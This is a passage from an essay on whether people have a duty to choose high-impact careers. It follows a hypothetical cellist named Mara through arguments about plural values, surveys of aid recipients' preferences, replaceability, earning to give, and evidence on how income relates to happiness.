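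Even if nobody can say which goods matter most, Mara could have a duty to do good as she sees it, and this duty could be as demanding as Singer's. A woman who believes that saving souls matters most might have to give up a comfortable parish in Surrey for a mission. If Mara thinks that beautiful music is among the greatest goods, she may have to take it to people who never hear any instead of joining the orchestra with the nicest hall. The objection would excuse her from working on malaria only if she really thought music was comparably important for other people, not if she just likes playing.

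Most people's values also overlap a good deal. A child who dies at three will never hear Brahms, study the stars, pray or look after her parents, so people who disagree about which of these matters most can agree that it is bad for her to die. Chappell thinks everyone should share effective altruism's basic goals, even though reasonable people can disagree about how to put them into practice. It is plausible that everyone should share the goal of preventing early death, but less plausible that everyone should accept every ranking people draw up in pursuit of those goals, because ranking also requires deciding how much a death matters compared with everything else.

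### Asking the people who are helped

The people Mara wants to help could also complain that somebody else's idea of benefit is being forced on them. Kant thought that beneficence means making other people's ends one's own. In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, he wrote that he could benefit someone only according to that person's idea of happiness, with exceptions for young children and the insane. He could refuse to provide things he didn't think would make the person happy, unless the person had a right to them. On this view, beneficence does require people to serve someone else's idea of benefit, but that someone is the recipient, not a philosopher or a donor.

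Until recently, donors knew little about what very poor people would choose. GiveWell wrote in *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) that very few researchers had asked people in low-income countries to compare outcomes such as saving lives and raising incomes. GiveWell paid for a survey by IDinsight, a research and advisory organisation. Redfern, Li and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods*.

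Between May and September 2019, interviewers surveyed 1,820 poor adults in two regions of Kenya and two of Ghana. The researchers picked regions with high rates of poverty and child mortality, sampled villages and urban communities within them, and asked local leaders which households were poorest. The respondents consumed an average of $329 worth of goods a year, and 44 per cent could read and write.

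In one part of the survey, interviewers described a new disease that would kill 20 people in every 1,000 over ten years. They asked how much people would pay for a medicine or vaccine that prevented five of those 20 deaths, and let them spread the payments over the ten years. Protecting 200 people should therefore save one life, so the researchers multiplied the average answer by 200 to get the value of preventing a death.

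| Person protected | Average payment offered | Implied value of preventing one death |
|---|---|---|
| The respondent | $393 | $78,600 |
| Respondent's child under 5 | $465 | $93,000 |
| Respondent's child aged 5 to 17 | $383 | $76,600 |

These amounts are adjusted for local prices. On the same basis, respondents consumed about $751 a year, so on average they would give up about half a year's consumption to reduce their own risk by half a percentage point. The table excludes the 37 per cent of respondents who showed a poor grasp of small probabilities. Even the remaining respondents had some trouble, since those first offered a medicine that prevented ten deaths would pay only about 50 per cent more than those first offered one that prevented five.

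Another part of the survey asked people to choose between two programmes for their community. In IDinsight's *Save a life or receive cash?* (2019), Programme A would save six children under five and give $1,000 each to five extremely poor families. Programme B would save five children and give $1,000 each to a larger number of families, which varied between questions. Redfern and colleagues estimated that people valued saving one more child's life as much as about 91 of these cash transfers, or $91,100. The estimate is very uncertain, with a standard error of 44 transfers, and the separate estimates were about 15 for Kenya and 201 for Ghana.

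One reason for the uncertainty is that many people wouldn't trade a life for money at all. Interviewers raised the number of families to 1,000 and then to 10,000, which would mean giving away $10 million. About 38 per cent of respondents still chose to save the extra child, including 24 per cent of Kenyans and 52 per cent of Ghanaians. Many of them argued that no amount of money could justify giving up the chance to save a life. Others talked about what a child might grow up to achieve.

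Respondents also compared programmes that would save people of different ages. If saving a child under five has a value of 1, their answers implied a value of 0.79 for saving someone aged 5 to 18, 0.11 for someone aged 19 to 40, and −0.71 for someone over 40. Taken literally, the negative value means that saving people over 40 makes things worse. The average respondent was 40, so it is hard to believe that respondents meant this. The preference for saving children is probably real, but the exact numbers are unreliable.

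IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences* combines the different methods into a central estimate of $65,906 for preventing the death of a child under five, 4.9 times the median value that GiveWell's staff had used. For people aged five and over, the estimate was $40,721, or 1.7 times the staff median. If Mara took the malaria job, she would be doing something that many people in places like these say they value very highly, and more than GiveWell's staff had.

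GiveWell responded by raising the value of saving a young child's life from 50 times that of doubling one person's consumption for a year to 100 times. It kept that ratio broadly unchanged in 2020, but said it didn't really trust the survey to give a coherent picture of what people wanted, because the questions were hard and respondents may have said what they thought sounded good. When it set new weights for saving people of different ages, it based them 60 per cent on the views of about 70 of its largest donors, 10 per cent on the earlier views of one staff member, and 30 per cent on a standard measure of years of life lost, which stood in partly for the survey. This was partly for practical reasons, since the donors had answered questions about newborns and stillbirths that the survey hadn't covered. But GiveWell also worried that respondents' answers might rest on opinions with which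 it fundamentally disagreed, which is a strange reason to discount them if the point of asking was to find out what respondents valued.

IDinsight tried again in 2025 with people in Kenya and India, using new techniques to make the answers more realistic. According to IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods*, the techniques did not make the answers more consistent. About a quarter of the Kenyan respondents still said that no number of cash transfers would persuade them to give up saving one more child. Nearly everyone refused to trade a young woman's access to family planning for any amount of cash for others.

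So many people refused the trade in both years that it is less likely they had merely misunderstood the question. But respondents were choosing among outcomes that a funder had already picked. Nobody asked them whether they would prefer a road, a church or a less corrupt governor, so their answers can't show that they most want health and cash. And a majority's preference doesn't settle what would benefit the rest. A family that would much rather have the $1,000 could still say that the programme served their neighbours' idea of benefit.

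### Private power over public matters

IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* says "prioritisation is power" and suggests GiveWell may be among the world's most democratic private foundations. GiveWell directed $397 million to health and development programmes in 2024. Survey respondents could influence how it spent the money, but they couldn't vote anyone out if they disliked the result.

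The political theorist Rob Reich makes a similar complaint in *Just Giving* (2018), arguing that large foundations exercise power over public matters, often with the help of tax breaks, without answering to voters or customers. In *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), Emma Saunders-Hastings argues that even generous and effective giving can be paternalistic and make donors and recipients unequal. For example, a district health office that spends $2 million a year might want to open a maternity ward when a foundation offers it $3 million, but only for malaria. The office would be foolish to refuse, and its best nurses may soon be working on malaria. More people may survive as a result, but the district no longer sets its own priorities.

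Bregman's critics think he overlooks this sort of problem. The Oxford Political Review essay points out that entrepreneurs and innovators fill his book while government and democracy hardly appear. It argues that he moves from the true claim that individuals have power to the false claim that only individuals do. Jacobin's *Rich and Successful Enough to Be Moral* argues that his suspicion of systemic change turns the book into shallow self-help. This is partly unfair, because one of his heroes is Ralph Nader, who got much of what he wanted by persuading Congress to pass laws. But a talented graduate could easily finish the book believing that she in particular is needed to solve the world's problems.

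Parr recognises that these objections threaten the duty he defends, to choose a career that reduces injustice. Philanthropy can make recipients more dependent, especially when the giver seeks power or status, and it can lack the accountability that would make it legitimate. He replies that it may be right to recommend something even when it is wrong to do it. He borrows an example from Victor Tadros. A boy is drowning in a lake, and the only boat holds one person. You can sail and I can't, but you refuse to go because your new suit would get wet. If I give you my claw hammer, you will jam it into the boy's eye and pull him out with it, keeping your suit dry. It would be wrong of you to save him that way when you could just get wet, but I should still give you the hammer.

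Parr thinks much philanthropy is like this. It may be wrong in some ways, but if rich and talented people would otherwise look after only themselves, we should keep recommending it. This is a good answer to someone who wants to stop encouraging philanthropy. It is less useful to Mara, who is asking what she ought to do. The example works only if the sailor refuses to get wet, and the sailor ought to get wet. If Mara can help in a way that leaves local people in charge, such as by working for the district health office on its own plans, she should do that instead. If she can't, and people will die without her help, it is doubtful that helping them is wrong at all.

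The objection also applies much more to some people than to others. As an ordinary employee of the malaria programme, Mara would have little power over anyone. A billionaire who funds the programme could change a country's health policy in a single conversation. So the people with the most resources may have the strongest duty to help and also the strongest reason not to decide alone how to help.

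### Beneficence as a task for institutions

Barrett argues that governments should be beneficent too, rather than leaving it to individuals to help people, and that justice doesn't always come first when it conflicts with beneficence. Political philosophers usually treat justice as the job of institutions and beneficence as a matter of individual conscience. Nozick left open whether rights must give way to avoid what he called "catastrophic moral horror". Barrett reads him as allowing that they may, and suggests that global poverty could be bad enough to qualify. He cites estimates that it costs about $4,500 to save the life of someone in extreme poverty, while the American government will spend about $10 million to save one American.

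Institutions could also fix two problems with a duty that leaves people free to choose when and how to help. People tend to put off such a duty and find excuses to believe they have done enough. Even if everyone did their part, they might all help the same village and neglect the next one. A government could collect the contributions as a tax and coordinate the spending. Barrett asks whether a duty to give 10 per cent of income should become a 10 per cent tax, perhaps with higher rates for the rich, and whether taxpayers should have a say in where the money goes.

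He doesn't think disagreement about values rules this out. If governments must stay neutral about controversial ideas of the good life, they may have to stop funding opera houses, but they could still pay for most of the help that poor people need, because hardly anyone disputes that it is good to stay alive. So a taxpayer who raises the plural-values objection has a better complaint about subsidising Mara's concerts than about paying for malaria treatment.

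Barrett deliberately leaves aside the question Reich and Saunders-Hastings care about most, which is who should decide what institutions a society has. An elected government has a better claim to decide than a billionaire, but only on behalf of its own citizens. The children Mara's programme protects can't vote in the country whose taxes would pay for it. Barrett's other main examples are farm animals and future generations, who can't vote anywhere. A government that answers only to its voters may neglect all of them, so private people have some reason to act even in a well-run democracy.

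Under a 10 per cent tax, Mara could keep playing in the orchestra and pay $4,500 a year. If the tax raised enough money to run the malaria programme properly, she might have done all she had to do. Until governments introduce something like it, the need remains, and campaigning for the tax could be some of the most useful work available. Even with the tax, the programme would need people as well as money, and if no salary attracted enough of them, someone would still have to go.

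## How much more good some careers do, and how well anyone can tell

Even if the malaria programme needs somebody, it matters how much better off its patients would be with Mara than with someone else in the job. A duty to choose work by its impact would require little of her if all her options did about equal good, and it couldn't guide her if nobody could tell which did more.

### How to estimate one person's impact

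Suppose Mara would save six lives a year at the malaria programme. If she turned the job down, the programme would hire the next candidate, Daniel, who would save five. The programme therefore saves only one more life a year with Mara than with Daniel. This is an example of replaceability, which means that when one person declines a job, someone else usually does it, perhaps nearly as well.

But Daniel will do something else if he doesn't get the job. Suppose he goes to a vaccination charity and saves two more lives a year than the person it would otherwise have hired. Mara's impact is then three lives a year: the one extra life she saves by doing the job instead of Daniel, plus the two extra he saves at the charity. If he becomes an estate agent instead, her impact is one. If the post would otherwise have stayed empty, it is six. So the same work, done equally well, could have an impact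 of one, three or six lives a year, depending on facts about other people that Mara will probably never learn. In principle, the calculation should also include what the person Daniel displaces does instead, and so on, but nobody could follow it very far.

At the trading firm, another trader could replace Mara, but he would probably keep most of his pay instead of donating it. If saving a life costs $5,000, her donations of $140,000 a year would save 28 lives annually, ignoring tax.

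### MacAskill's argument for earning to give

MacAskill gives four reasons why Sophie, his graduate with two job offers, would do more good in the better-paid job than at the charity. One is that the higher salary would let her pay for two charity workers instead of working as one herself.

Money is also easy to direct. Sophie can send it to the best charity she knows of, but she can work only for a charity that will hire her. MacAskill cites data in which the best health programmes in poor countries do about 60 times as much good per dollar as the median. He adds that Sophie should expect to change her mind about which problem matters most over the next thirty years. A donor can quickly switch from malaria to climate change, but somebody who has spent her career on malaria can't easily move into green technology.

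His remaining reason is replaceability. If Sophie would save ten lives a week at the charity and her replacement would save nine, her taking the job saves only one extra life a week.

These advantages multiply. MacAskill guesses that a typical graduate could fund two charity workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined. He also guesses that half the good she would have done at that charity would happen without her. On these guesses, she would do 40 times as much good by earning to give (2 × 10 ÷ 0.5).

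Most of that comes from the factor of ten, which assumes that Sophie's job offer is from a fairly ordinary charity. If Mara's malaria programme is already one of the best, the factor is one and the total falls from 40 to four. The argument also assumes that charities can turn money into good staff. A programme that can pay the salary but can't find a suitable applicant gains little from another donation, and anyone who can do the job is hard to replace. The same reasoning that favours a lucrative career for Sophie could therefore favour working at the charity for someone with a rare skill.

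Replaceability can also excuse people from useful work. Cholbi says that Gina may turn down the lobbying job partly because her classmates could do it just as well. But other immunologists could presumably do her research, too, so if she discounts the lives her lobbying would save, she also has to discount the treatments her research might produce. Similarly, if the next cellist is nearly as good as Mara, few people in the audience would notice if Mara left music to work on malaria.

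The excuse also fails if everybody uses it. If all of Gina's classmates leave the lobbying to one another, nobody gets the drug approved, and the next person able to take it on could do a great deal of good.

### How many lives a doctor saves

Greg Lewis, a British doctor, kept lowering his estimate of how much good he was doing. In 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 2)*, he starts by dividing the health benefits of medicine among the doctors who provide it, which gives about 70 lives saved per doctor over a career. He measures ill health in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death, and he counts preventing 30 of them as saving one life.

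But Britain already has about 300 doctors for every 100,000 people. When Lewis left clinical practice, his colleagues took over the most important work he would have done and dropped the least important of their own. To estimate what one more doctor adds, he compared countries with different numbers of doctors. On his best-fitting curve, a 301st doctor would reduce the yearly burden of ill health from 26,678 DALYs to 26,673. Preventing five DALYs a year for forty years adds up to 200, the equivalent of saving about seven lives.

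Countries with more doctors also tend to be richer, and wealth improves health in other ways. After Lewis adjusted for wealth, education, sanitation and inequality, the estimated benefit halved to about 100 DALYs, or three lives, per career and was no longer statistically significant. He then suggested dividing by at least two because nurses and other staff share the credit, and by at least two again because medical schools have a fixed number of places, so someone else would have taken his. That leaves less than one life, though Lewis settles on one or two.

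80,000 Hours' *Can one person make a difference?*, part of the online version of Todd's guide, puts the figure at three lives. The guide presents this as already allowing for nurses and replaceability, although Lewis made those corrections afterwards. It suggests that a doctor in rural India or Nigeria, where doctors are much scarcer, might save six to 30 lives. In EconTalk's *Making Your 80,000 Hours Count* (2026), Todd told the economist Russ Roberts that the British estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten.

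Lewis found that he could do more good by donating some of his salary than through his clinical work. In his first year as a doctor he gave away about £10,000, half of it to global health charities. That half was worth about $8,000, enough to save 1.6 lives at $5,000 each, while his clinical work that year saved perhaps 0.1 lives.

The $5,000 figure comes from GiveWell. *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, lists the average cost per life saved as $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for medicine to prevent malaria, $4,500 for cash incentives to vaccinate infants and $5,500 for mosquito nets. These figures are for grants made between 2022 and 2024.

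If saving a life costs $5,000, Mara could save 36 lives over forty years by giving away a tenth of her orchestra salary. That is more than ten times as many as Lewis would have saved in a whole career of clinical work. It is also nearly as many as she would save over forty years at the malaria programme if her only contribution there were to save one more life a year than Daniel would.

### How much programmes differ

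The belief that some careers do far more good than others grew partly out of data on health programmes. In 2013, the philosopher Toby Ord noted that the best of about 100 health programmes in poor countries did around 50 times as much good per dollar as the median. In 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023), Todd checked whether the pattern held elsewhere. The table compares the top 2.5 per cent of programmes in several of his datasets with the median and the mean.

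| Programmes | Top 2.5% compared with the median | Top 2.5% compared with the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Health in poorer countries | 52 times | 11 times |
| Public health in the UK | 120 times | 15 times |
| US social policy (harmful programmes excluded) | 68 times | 16 times |
| Education in poorer countries | 220 times | 20 times |
| Reducing greenhouse gases | 18 times | 8 times |
| Education in the UK | 2.3 times | 2.2 times |

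The comparison with the mean is usually fairer, because a few excellent programmes pull the mean far above the median, and somebody who picked a programme at random would sometimes choose one of them. They could also choose a harmful one, since about 19 per cent of the American social programmes made people worse off.

Todd thinks these figures exaggerate the differences that anyone could have known about beforehand. If 1,000 people buy lottery tickets and one wins, the results differ enormously, but all the tickets were worth the same before the draw. Measurement errors also exaggerate the differences, because the effect of a programme at the top of a list has probably been overestimated. The data Ord used implied that $1,000 spent on mosquito nets would prevent 90 DALYs. By 2022, GiveWell's estimate was equivalent to about six. GiveWell (2017) also reports finding errors that had made another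 of the published estimates wrong by a factor of about 100.

The results of even good trials may not hold if conditions change. In trials, vitamin A supplements cut deaths among young children by 19 per cent on average. GiveWell now expects a reduction of 1 to 11 per cent in the places it has modelled, though it still considers the supplements highly cost-effective.

After allowing for such problems, Todd estimates that the best measurable programmes for a given problem are three to ten times as good as the mean, and probably closer to three. The data leave out research and lobbying, which are hard to measure and may include some of the best options. With those included, he thinks the best might be about ten times as good as the mean, and perhaps up to 100 times.

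### Where "hundreds of times" comes from

Penguin claims in its description of Todd's 2026 book that "some careers have hundreds of times more impact than others". Todd's tenfold estimate for programmes wouldn't support that on its own, but he and his colleagues also make two comparisons that show much larger differences.

*The world's biggest problems*, by 80,000 Hours, estimates that choosing the right problem could increase a person's impact by more than 100 times. *Why the problem you work on is the biggest driver*, also by 80,000 Hours, argues that some problems are over 100 times bigger than others and some are over 100 times more neglected, which together could make a difference of 10,000 times. But it concedes that there are strong arguments against acting on that number.

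The other comparison is between people. By 1968, doctors knew that a drip of glucose and salt could prevent death from cholera, but drips were hard to provide in poor places. David Nalin, an American working in a refugee camp, showed that patients could drink the solution instead. The treatment has since saved more than 50 million lives, or about 1.25 million a year. Somebody else would have discovered it eventually, so Todd guesses that Nalin brought it forward by five months. That would mean Nalin saved about 500,000 lives, more than 100,000 times as many as an ordinary British doctor saves.

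The five-month figure is only a guess, but even if Nalin had been just a week ahead of somebody else, he would have saved about 24,000 lives. So some careers have done hundreds of times more good than others.

Nalin's example doesn't show that anyone could have chosen such a career in advance, because Todd picked him for how his work turned out. To estimate what a young doctor could expect from going into research, we would have to average Nalin's results with those of everyone who worked just as hard and discovered nothing. Todd grants that luck played a part, but points out that Nalin had also chosen to work on one of the most harmful diseases of his time.

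### From programmes to people

If one programme does ten times as much good per dollar as another, a donor who switches to it does ten times as much good. An employee who makes the same switch doesn't always do ten times as much good. Suppose two charities each spend $1 million a year, and the better one saves 200 lives while the other saves 20. If Mara would make either of them 2 per cent more effective, she would save four lives a year at the better charity and 0.4 at the other, the same tenfold difference. But the better charity may attract such good applicants that she would improve it by only 0.2 per cent. She would then save 0.4 lives a year at either one.

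A programme's effectiveness is therefore a poor guide to how much good one more employee would do there. A capable person could still achieve the most at the best charities, if those charities are growing quickly and can't find staff. Mara would have to ask the malaria programme how hard the job was to fill, and how much better she seemed than the next candidate.

The programme might not know which of them would do the job better. Employers check applicants' records, interview them and test them, and still make bad appointments. If their ratings had a correlation of 0.4 with later job performance, the ratings would account for only 16 per cent of the variation in performance. Mara was expected to save six lives a year and Daniel five, and ratings that imprecise could easily put them in the wrong order. If Daniel would really have saved seven, the programme would save one fewer life a year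 with Mara in the job.

Small errors in estimates matter most when people choose among extremes. Lewis calculated that if estimates of programmes' effectiveness had a correlation of 0.9 with the truth, the top programmes would be about half as good as they looked. When Todd repeated the exercise with a correlation of 0.5, the top programmes were 50 times less effective than they looked. Those calculations are about programmes that researchers have already measured, whereas Mara is trying to predict her own performance over forty years in a job she has never done.

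She could improve her chances by exploring several kinds of work, as Todd advises. He also advises people to build useful skills and choose among promising options partly by what they turn out to be good at. This is sensible, but it means a graduate often won't know which career she supposedly has a duty to choose until she has spent years in one or two others.

### Advice that keeps changing

Even people who have spent years studying which careers do the most good have changed their advice a great deal. In 2013, MacAskill was encouraging altruistic graduates to consider Wall Street. The Uehiro Centre's *If you want to do the most good* reports that about two years later he wrote that promoting earning to give so heavily had been "a marketing strategy". By then he thought only a small proportion of people should do it, and effective altruist organisations were telling him they were shorter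 of talent than money.

Many young people took this to mean that the organisations needed them. *The career and the community*, a 2019 essay by someone working on AI safety, says that talented graduates without much experience couldn't get the jobs and became disillusioned with the movement. 80,000 Hours then explained that the organisations were short of particular skills, such as the ability to do excellent research on AI safety. The essay recommends that most effective altruists spend their first few years building skills, contacts and credentials, often outside the movement.

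Views about which problems matter most were changing too. In 2016, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, 80,000 Hours rated risks from artificial intelligence as more than a thousand times more promising to work on than health in the developing world. The ranking depends on facts and on disputed values, such as how much weight to give to people who haven't been born, and readers could take a quiz to see how it changed with different assumptions. By 2026, Todd was telling the podcast host Qureshi that AI would transform every aspect of society, and that it was a mistake to think only technical researchers could help.

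The advisers weren't necessarily careless, since a movement that gains rich donors should stop asking so many graduates to become donors, and more people should work on AI if it becomes more powerful. But someone with a duty to do whatever seemed most useful would have had good reason to train as a trader in 2012 and to regret it by 2016. MacAskill had predicted something like this when he argued that our views about the best cause would change. The likelihood of such changes is a good reason to donate, or to learn skills that are useful for many problems, rather than promise forty years to one of them.

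### Doing harm in order to give

Earning to give has a further problem if the job itself does harm. MacAskill defends some "morally controversial" careers, such as engineering for an oil company, but not "reprehensible" ones, such as contract killing. He argues that if Sophie turned down the oil job, someone else would do it and emit at least as much carbon dioxide, so taking the job makes nobody worse off and her donations help others. MacAskill compares her to Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis less efficiently than a replacement would have and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews.

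The Uehiro Centre essay objects that replaceability sets no limit on what this argument can justify. A drug dealer could also say that if he didn't sell the drugs, somebody else would, and would give less to the poor. In a comment on the essay, Chappell proposed that the argument can't justify jobs that violate people's rights, as a hitman's does and an honest banker's doesn't. The author replied that the job of ten hitmen still seems reprehensible even if each gives the same victim a dose of poison too small to kill him by itself.

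Chappell's limit could handle that case if taking part in a murder violates the victim's rights. Either way, the limit comes from a rule about how to treat people rather than a calculation of impact. A person with a duty to do high-impact work would need such a rule too.

The most famous attempt at earning to give ended in fraud. In *Wealth or work?*, an essay for King's Business School, Michaelson and Tosti-Kharas describe how Sam Bankman-Fried became a vegan as a student and considered working to help farmed animals. A meeting with MacAskill reportedly persuaded him to get rich instead. He founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave large sums to charitable and political causes, and was worth about $26 billion in early 2022. By the end of the year, FTX was bankrupt and his fortune was gone. A New York jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023.

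Some of the damage fell on the causes he had wanted to help, so the good his earnings did was less secure than it had looked. FTX's bankruptcy filings included attempts to recover money promised to charities, and a charity that must repay a donation may have to dismiss staff it hired with the money.

MacAskill's argument doesn't justify what Bankman-Fried did. Another employee wouldn't have committed the fraud in his place, and fraud violates people's rights on any account. One disaster is also weak evidence about ordinary donors. Todd gives the example of Fred Mulder, an Oxford student who thought he would be a terrible social worker. Mulder spent his stipend on a chest of Picasso prints and became an art dealer. He gave to charity for decades and started a group whose members have raised millions.

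Bankman-Fried's case counts against relying on expected impact to choose a career. If a few people do most of the good, anyone estimating impact will be drawn to small chances of enormous success. The ambition and appetite for risk behind such choices can also cause enormous harm, which is much harder to estimate beforehand than the donations are. Todd now advises people to earn to give only in work that is at least morally neutral.

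### If the difference is tenfold, or nobody can predict it

Suppose Mara's best option does ten times as much good as an average job. That ratio alone doesn't determine whether she has a duty to take it, because the difference in good done could still be very small. If an average job saves one life a decade and the best one saves one a year, the difference over forty years is 36 lives. Followers of Singer would think that more than enough to outweigh a career in music, while Pummer might not.

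At $5,000 a life, Mara could save exactly 36 lives by giving away a tenth of her orchestra salary. Someone who thinks she must do as much good as possible won't be satisfied with that, because she could take the better job and donate as well. But if her duty is to do a certain amount of good, a tenfold difference between jobs is small enough for her to make up by donating.

If the best job did a hundred times as much good as the average one, the difference would be 396 lives. She would have to donate $1.98 million to make up for it, but she would earn only $1.8 million in forty years with the orchestra. The case for a duty that covers work as well as money is therefore much stronger if Todd's higher estimates are right.

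The differences might also be real but impossible to predict. Suppose 1,000 people go into medical research and one of them will make a discovery that saves 500,000 lives, but nobody can tell which one. Each of them saves 500 lives in expectation. None of them has a duty to be the next Nalin, and the 999 who discover nothing have done nothing wrong. But their uncertainty doesn't excuse them from going into research, because 500 expected lives is far more than most jobs offer.

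If Mara couldn't even tell which fields were likely to produce discoveries, a duty to choose her work by its impact would give her almost no guidance. She might still have a duty to find out more and to avoid jobs that clearly do harm, but she could fulfil both duties and still join the orchestra.

Mara's real position is somewhere between these cases, and she knows more about what her money would do than about what her work would do. Even if saving a life costs ten times as much as GiveWell estimates, a tenth of her orchestra salary would save three or four people over her career, about as many as 80,000 Hours estimates a British doctor saves. Nobody can say with similar confidence that the malaria programme would do better with her than with Daniel. This uncertainty gives her some excuse for not taking the job, but not for keeping all her money.

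## What high-impact work costs the advantaged, and whether moral pressure works

How much Mara may keep for herself depends partly on how badly she would miss what she gave up. Both Singer's weak principle and Bruno-Niño and Werner's Position to Benefit principle require her to help if doing so takes little sacrifice. Researchers have measured fairly well how much worse off people are with less money, but it is much harder to measure how much worse off someone is if she spends her working life on something she wouldn't otherwise have chosen.

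### Giving away a tenth

In *Giving isn't demanding* (2018), MacAskill, Andreas Mogensen and Toby Ord propose a duty that they think nobody could reasonably call too demanding. Their "very weak principle of sacrifice" is that most middle-class people in rich countries ought to use at least 10 per cent of their income to improve other people's lives effectively. By "middle-class" they mean the upper half of earners, and they exempt people with unusually high living costs, such as those who need expensive care because of a disability.

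Aloyo (2023) sets out the three philosophers' evidence and disputes some of it in *Effective altruism, tithing, and a principle of progressive giving*. The philosophers compare people on different incomes and estimate that having 10% less income lowers the average American's happiness by about 0.1 points on a ten-point scale. They also cite a study in which people who gave money away reported being happier, though they admit that nobody in the study had to give up money they had already planned to spend.

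Aloyo doubts that the sacrifice is small for everyone in the upper half. He imagines a school secretary in New York who takes home $40,000 a year, slightly more than the median American income. A typical one-bedroom flat would cost him $32,400 a year and childcare for a baby would cost about $15,000, leaving him $7,400 short before he bought any food. He could live more cheaply, but few people would call giving up a tenth of his income, or $4,000 a year, a very weak sacrifice. Mara would earn about as much in the orchestra, but she could spare a tenth far more easily because she has no child, no debts and a family to fall back on. Aloyo concludes that the percentage should rise with income and that wealth should count too.

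### Whether money stops mattering

If extra money stopped making people happier at some point below $60,000, Mara could turn down the trading firm's salary without losing any happiness. In 2010, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 responses from Americans to yes-or-no questions about their feelings the day before. Average happiness seemed to rise with income up to about $75,000 and then level off.

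Matthew Killingsworth contradicted them in 2021. He had used phone prompts to ask 33,391 employed Americans how they felt, on a scale from very bad to very good, typically three times a day for several weeks. Their average happiness kept rising with income well past $200,000 a year.

The two sides then reanalysed the phone data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) conclude that happiness levels off at about $100,000 only among the least happy 15 to 20 per cent. They suggest that this group's remaining troubles may be ones that a high income doesn't relieve, such as bereavement or depression. For most people, happiness keeps rising with the logarithm of income, and for the happiest 30 per cent it rises faster above $100,000. The older survey missed this continued rise because its yes-or-no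 questions couldn't distinguish a happy person from a very happy one.

Even in the unhappy group, happiness may not level off as income rises. In *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, Arslan (2024) points out that the three researchers assumed the $100,000 threshold instead of estimating it, and that their method allowed happiness to jump at that income. When he estimated the curve's shape from the data, he found no strong evidence of levelling off. So the logarithmic curve, on which giving up a tenth of income is the same sacrifice for everybody, fits these data fairly well.

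Happiness also varies very little with income. Median happiness differed by about five points out of 100 between people with household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000.

The differences look larger when researchers ask how satisfied people are with their lives and include the very rich. Knowledge at Wharton, a business-school publication, describes a later study in which Killingsworth compared ordinary workers with millionaires and members of the Forbes 400. People on low incomes scored just above 4 out of 7, and the wealthiest scored close to 6. But Mara's three offers are much closer together than the incomes of those two groups.

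### From $200,000 to $60,000

Mara would have $60,000 a year before tax whether she took the malaria job or became a trader and gave away the rest. On a logarithmic curve that rises five points between $15,000 and $250,000, dropping from $200,000 to $60,000 lowers her score by about two points out of 100 (5 × ln(200/60) ÷ ln(250/15)). In Kahneman and Deaton's data, a fourfold difference in income, slightly larger than Mara's, mattered about as much as the difference between a weekday and a weekend, and less than a third as much as a headache.

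The figure compares people who earn $200,000 with others who earn $60,000, so Mara wouldn't necessarily lose two points if she took a pay cut. Most of the lower earners have never earned much more, and they chose their flats and made their friends on that income. Some of the difference may not come from money, because cheerful people may find it easier to get well-paid jobs, and illness can reduce both income and happiness.

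Aloyo adds that losing money generally feels worse than never having had it. Testing this requires following the same people over time. In *Money, Well-Being, and Loss Aversion*, Boyce, Wood and colleagues used data that tracked 28,723 people in Germany between 2001 and 2009. After allowing for changes in employment, health and family, they found that a large fall in income reduced life satisfaction about twice as much as an equivalent rise increased it. British data on psychological distress showed a similar imbalance.

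Even so, both effects were small. If their German estimates apply to an income drop as steep as Mara's, her life satisfaction would fall by about 0.23 points on a scale from 0 to 10, whereas an equally steep rise would add about 0.11. *Which is most important for mental health*, a study of British households, also found little evidence that changes in income strongly affect mental health. But many of the income drops in such data were probably unwelcome, and a cut that somebody chooses for a cause she believes in might hurt less.

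The order in which Mara takes the two jobs could therefore matter. At 24 she has never earned $200,000 a year, so if she takes the malaria job now, she forgoes a gain. If she first spends ten years as a trader, buys a house and sends her children to expensive schools, switching to the malaria job will be a loss. A trader who intends to give away most of her pay has a similar reason to start giving with her first salary, before she gets used to living on it.

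### What the pay figures leave out

The malaria programme pays $15,000 more than the orchestra, so by the same calculation Mara would gain about half a point of happiness by giving up music. That plainly leaves out some of what she would lose. A trader can use studies of income to estimate roughly what she would sacrifice by giving money away, but those studies don't measure what a cellist would sacrifice by no longer being one.

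MacAskill, Mogensen and Ord define a demanding duty as one that requires a large sacrifice of well-being or self-interest, and they expressly set aside losses of autonomy and of personal projects. That simplification is reasonable for a duty to give away a tenth of one's income, since most people can pursue the same projects on the rest. But a duty to change careers could require someone to give up a project, so showing that the pay cut would do them little harm isn't enough to defend it.

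Asking people how they feel might not measure their sacrifice correctly either. Aloyo takes an example from the philosophers Christian Barry and Holly Lawford-Smith, in which a miser is distraught at giving away a little money, while a doctor spends her life treating poor people in hard conditions and loves it. If distress were the measure, the miser would have made the greater sacrifice. Barry and Lawford-Smith would instead ask how a loss of that kind should reasonably affect people, judging partly by what most people find onerous. Most people know what it is like to have less money, but very few know how it feels to leave an orchestra, so this test works better for money than for careers.

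Todd is more optimistic about useful work. According to the Hoover Institution's introduction to his interview with Russ Roberts, engaging work, supportive colleagues and meaningful problems make a career fulfilling, and a big salary adds little. If he is right, someone who would find public health absorbing may lose almost nothing by choosing it over trading. But by the same criteria, Mara could lose a lot by leaving music, since she already has engaging work in view and probably colleagues she would like.

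The introduction also says that 80,000 Hours kept an average of 95 per cent of its staff each year while Todd was building it. At that rate, about 60 per cent of employees would still be there after ten years, which is evidence against the idea that high-impact work is generally miserable. But these people had chosen the work and been selected for it. Their staying doesn't show how a reluctant cellist would feel, or how tired the people who left had become.

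A well-paid job can also have drawbacks that don't show up in pay figures. *Income trajectories and self-rated health status in the UK* found that as people's household incomes rose, they became more satisfied with their lives but less satisfied with their leisure. A trader who gives away most of her salary could lose her evenings while keeping little of the money that usually makes up for losing them.

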